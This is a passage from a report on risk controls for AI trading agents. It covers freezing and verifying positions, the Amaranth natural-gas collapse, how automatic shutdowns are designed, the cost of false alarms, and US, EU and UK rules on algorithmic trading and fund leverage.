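4. Inform lenders and supervisors where contracts or rules require it, or where the firm will need their cooperation.

The freeze should be automatic and take seconds. Verification should take minutes or hours, depending on how fast the market is moving. The operator should choose in advance who makes the third decision, and that person should not depend on the agent's profits. At LJM, the chief risk officer recommended closing positions, but the founder refused.

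Acting early is usually much cheaper. On the first day, the put seller could buy back all its puts for $3,670. After a 5% fall in the index and a rise in implied volatility to 30%, the same purchase would cost about $65,000. The next table shows the operator's choices at that point. Results include the original premium and ignore dealing costs. In the crash column, the index drops to 80 immediately and implied volatility reaches 60%.

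| Choice after the 5% fall | Result if the index recovers | Result if it crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Gain of $3,670 | Loss of $605,000 |
| Buy 50,000 puts with a strike of 80 | About even | Loss of $332,000 |
| Buy back half the puts | Loss of $29,000 | Loss of $333,000 |
| Buy back all the puts | Loss of $61,000 | Loss of $61,000 |

The table's price for distant puts assumes 30% implied volatility. At 45%, they would cost about $24,500 instead of $3,300. Even with the puts, the position could lose about $500,000 if the index is at 80 or below at expiry. For a position this small in a busy market, closing at once is the best choice. A hedge or a slow reduction makes more sense when the position is too large to close quickly without moving the price.

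The fourth step, telling lenders, requires some care. Lenders who learn of a problem late may stop cooperating, as Archegos's brokers did when it asked them to wait. But news of a large, troubled position can lead other traders to bet against it. The firm should freeze and verify first, which may take only an hour, then give each lender accurate figures and a plan.

### Amaranth and the cost of a forced exit

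Amaranth Advisors, an $8 billion US hedge fund, collapsed in September 2006 after making very large bets on natural gas. It mostly bought gas for delivery in winter and sold gas for delivery in summer, so it profited when the gap between the two prices widened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) found that the fund had at times held 40% of all outstanding winter contracts on NYMEX, the main US exchange for gas futures. Its purchases helped widen the price gaps it was betting on.

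Amaranth's energy trades gained more than $1 billion in April. In May, the fund tried to sell some of its positions but could not find enough buyers at the prices in its accounts, and it lost over $1 billion that month. A trader later told investigators that the fund could have got out for "maybe a billion dollars". It decided to wait instead, then added to its positions in June and July.

In August, NYMEX told the fund to cut its holdings in two contracts. The fund did so, but moved the positions to ICE, an electronic exchange with no such limits. Within days, its total exposure was growing again. A limit that covers only one venue can therefore fail even when the trader obeys it.

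On 29 August, NYMEX asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the final half hour before a contract expired. The fund finished selling by about 1:15 p.m. Another large trader kept buying, and the price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. On nearly 100,000 contracts, a one-cent move was worth $10 million. Amaranth lost almost $600 million that day but still reported a gain of $631 million for August.

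The loss raised the collateral Amaranth had to post by $944 million the next day, and the total requirement passed $3 billion by 8 September. The fund could no longer afford the purchases that had supported the prices of its positions, and those prices fell. On 17 September, a rival offered between 45 and 60 cents for a price gap that had ended the previous trading day at $1.15. Amaranth refused, and four days later the gap was 58 cents.

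Amaranth sold its energy positions on 20 September and liquidated the rest of the fund. ABI's *JPMorgan Suit Dismissal Upheld by New York Appeals Court* puts the fund's total loss on natural gas at $6.6 billion. Amaranth alleged in a lawsuit that two firms had each wanted a $1.85 billion concession to take over the positions, according to *Amaranth Sues JPMorgan for $1billion*. The courts dismissed the suit.

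The forced exit was so expensive because the prices in Amaranth's accounts had depended on Amaranth continuing to buy. Some of the reported profit had never been available to a seller of that size. An exit in May would probably have cost far less than one in September, so it is better to limit such a position while the market can still absorb its sale.

### What an automatic shutdown should do

An automatic shutdown that sells everything could turn a false alarm or a brief price move into a permanent loss. If many agents use the same trigger, their sales can set off further shutdowns, as stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes. Limits that only stopped agents from trading did not have this effect.

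By default, a shutdown should block trades that add risk and leave existing positions in place until someone has checked them. It can close positions automatically if they are small, for example less than 1% of what the market trades in a day, and the prices are current. For larger positions, the operator should write a plan before the agent starts trading that sets a maximum daily sale and specifies a hedge to use while the sale continues.

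Stopping an agent completely can also be dangerous. An agent that hedges options has to keep adjusting its hedge, and a protective option may expire while the agent is switched off. The events of 29 August also show that a trader large enough to move prices can lose money by stopping. The operator therefore needs a person or a simple separate program that can take over the hedges but is only allowed to reduce risk.

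### False alarms and legitimate sellers of insurance

False alarms are likely to be common because most agents do not have hidden tail exposure. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 agents and 50 of them have it. If a test finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, it produces 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

The cost of those false alarms depends on how the firm responds. If each agent manages $1 million and normally earns 0.5% a month, freezing one completely for a day costs about $240 in lost earnings, so 48 false alarms cost less than $12,000. If the firm instead closes and later reopens all of the agent's positions each time, at a cost of 1% of their value, the total is $480,000. A firm can therefore afford a sensitive test if its first response is only a freeze. It should also record false alarms and adjust the test, because staff who see too many will start to ignore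 them.

Some alarms will correctly find large tail exposure that is perfectly legitimate. Insurers, and investors who sell puts with enough capital behind them, provide a useful service. An agent may do the same if it meets these conditions:

- Its mandate allows it to sell insurance, and its owner knows this.
- Its reports give the loss in a severe crash in dollars, calculated by someone else.
- Cash or other reliable capital can cover that loss and the margin calls before it.
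- A limit keeps the position from growing just because recent results have been good.

Investors need to know how much a strategy could lose, not just its name. LJM's investors knew that it sold options, but they didn't know how much its own stress tests showed they could lose.

Fully funding the trade also makes it look less attractive. An owner would need to set aside about $4.5 million to cover the worst possible loss on 50,000 puts. The monthly premium of $3,670 is a 0.08% return on that amount, compared with 0.37% on the put seller's $1 million. Most of the apparent skill came from leaving out the capital needed to cover losses. An owner with $20 million could reasonably hold the same short puts, since a 20% crash would cost about 3% of that capital.

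### Trading-control rules in the US, EU and UK

Existing rules on algorithmic trading do more to stop faulty orders than to limit what a position can lose. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to check orders against credit and capital limits and to block obvious errors. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) reports that the SEC kept the rule's requirements unchanged, including the requirement that the chief executive confirm compliance each year. FINRA Rule 2360 requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading. That approval concerns the customer's finances and experience, and Wang and Saxena point out that it does not cover the software that places the orders.

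FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves FINRA "Intraday Margin Standards"* reports that the SEC has approved FINRA standards that replace the $25,000 minimum for frequent day traders with a requirement to hold enough equity for their market exposure at each point in the day. Brokers may monitor this in real time or calculate shortfalls at the end of the day. A broker that waits until the end of the day could discover an agent's excessive exposure hours too late. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange also gave its floor brokers wider use of pre-trade controls and kill switches in March 2026.

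The EU rules are more detailed. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, and a set of technical standards called RTS 6. In its February *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, lists five controls that firms should normally apply to each instrument:

- limits on how far an order's price may be from the market price
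- a maximum value per order
- a maximum volume per order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how often a strategy may repeat automatically

Firms must have hard blocks that traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order. Trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm chooses an order's price, timing or size, even when a human approves the order, so adding a human approval step to an AI agent does not exempt it from the rules. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it. ESMA suggests new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. ESMA's briefing is a nonbinding tool for supervisors, but the laws it explains are binding.

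None of the five controls limits the loss on a position. The put seller could pass all five while collecting its $3,670 through modest orders at fair prices. A firm would have to add its own stress-loss or maximum-loss limit.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has related rules in MAR 7A of its handbook. An August 2025 review of trading firms' controls introduced no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a proposal to move the separate standards for trading venues into the FCA's handbook.

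Rules on fund leverage address the problem more directly, but several rely on VaR. SEC Rule 18f-4 generally limits the 20-day 99% VaR of a mutual fund that uses derivatives heavily to twice that of a reference portfolio, or to 20% of the fund's net assets if no suitable reference exists. EU retail funds known as UCITS can use similar limits, which the UK has kept. At 20% volatility, the put seller's 20-day VaR is about 12% of its capital, roughly the same as the index fund's, so the put seller would pass. Rule 18f-4 also requires regular stress tests, which would reveal the danger, but it doesn't cap the losses they show.

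Hedge funds in the EU have more freedom. Their managers set a maximum level of leverage and report it, and supervisors can impose a lower one. A revised EU directive that took effect in April 2026 added fixed caps for funds that make loans, generally 175% of net assets for open-ended funds and 300% for closed-ended ones. These caps don't cover an options fund, and none of the fund rules covers a retail customer's own account or a company's treasury. There, the main constraints are the broker's margin rules and the operator's own limits.
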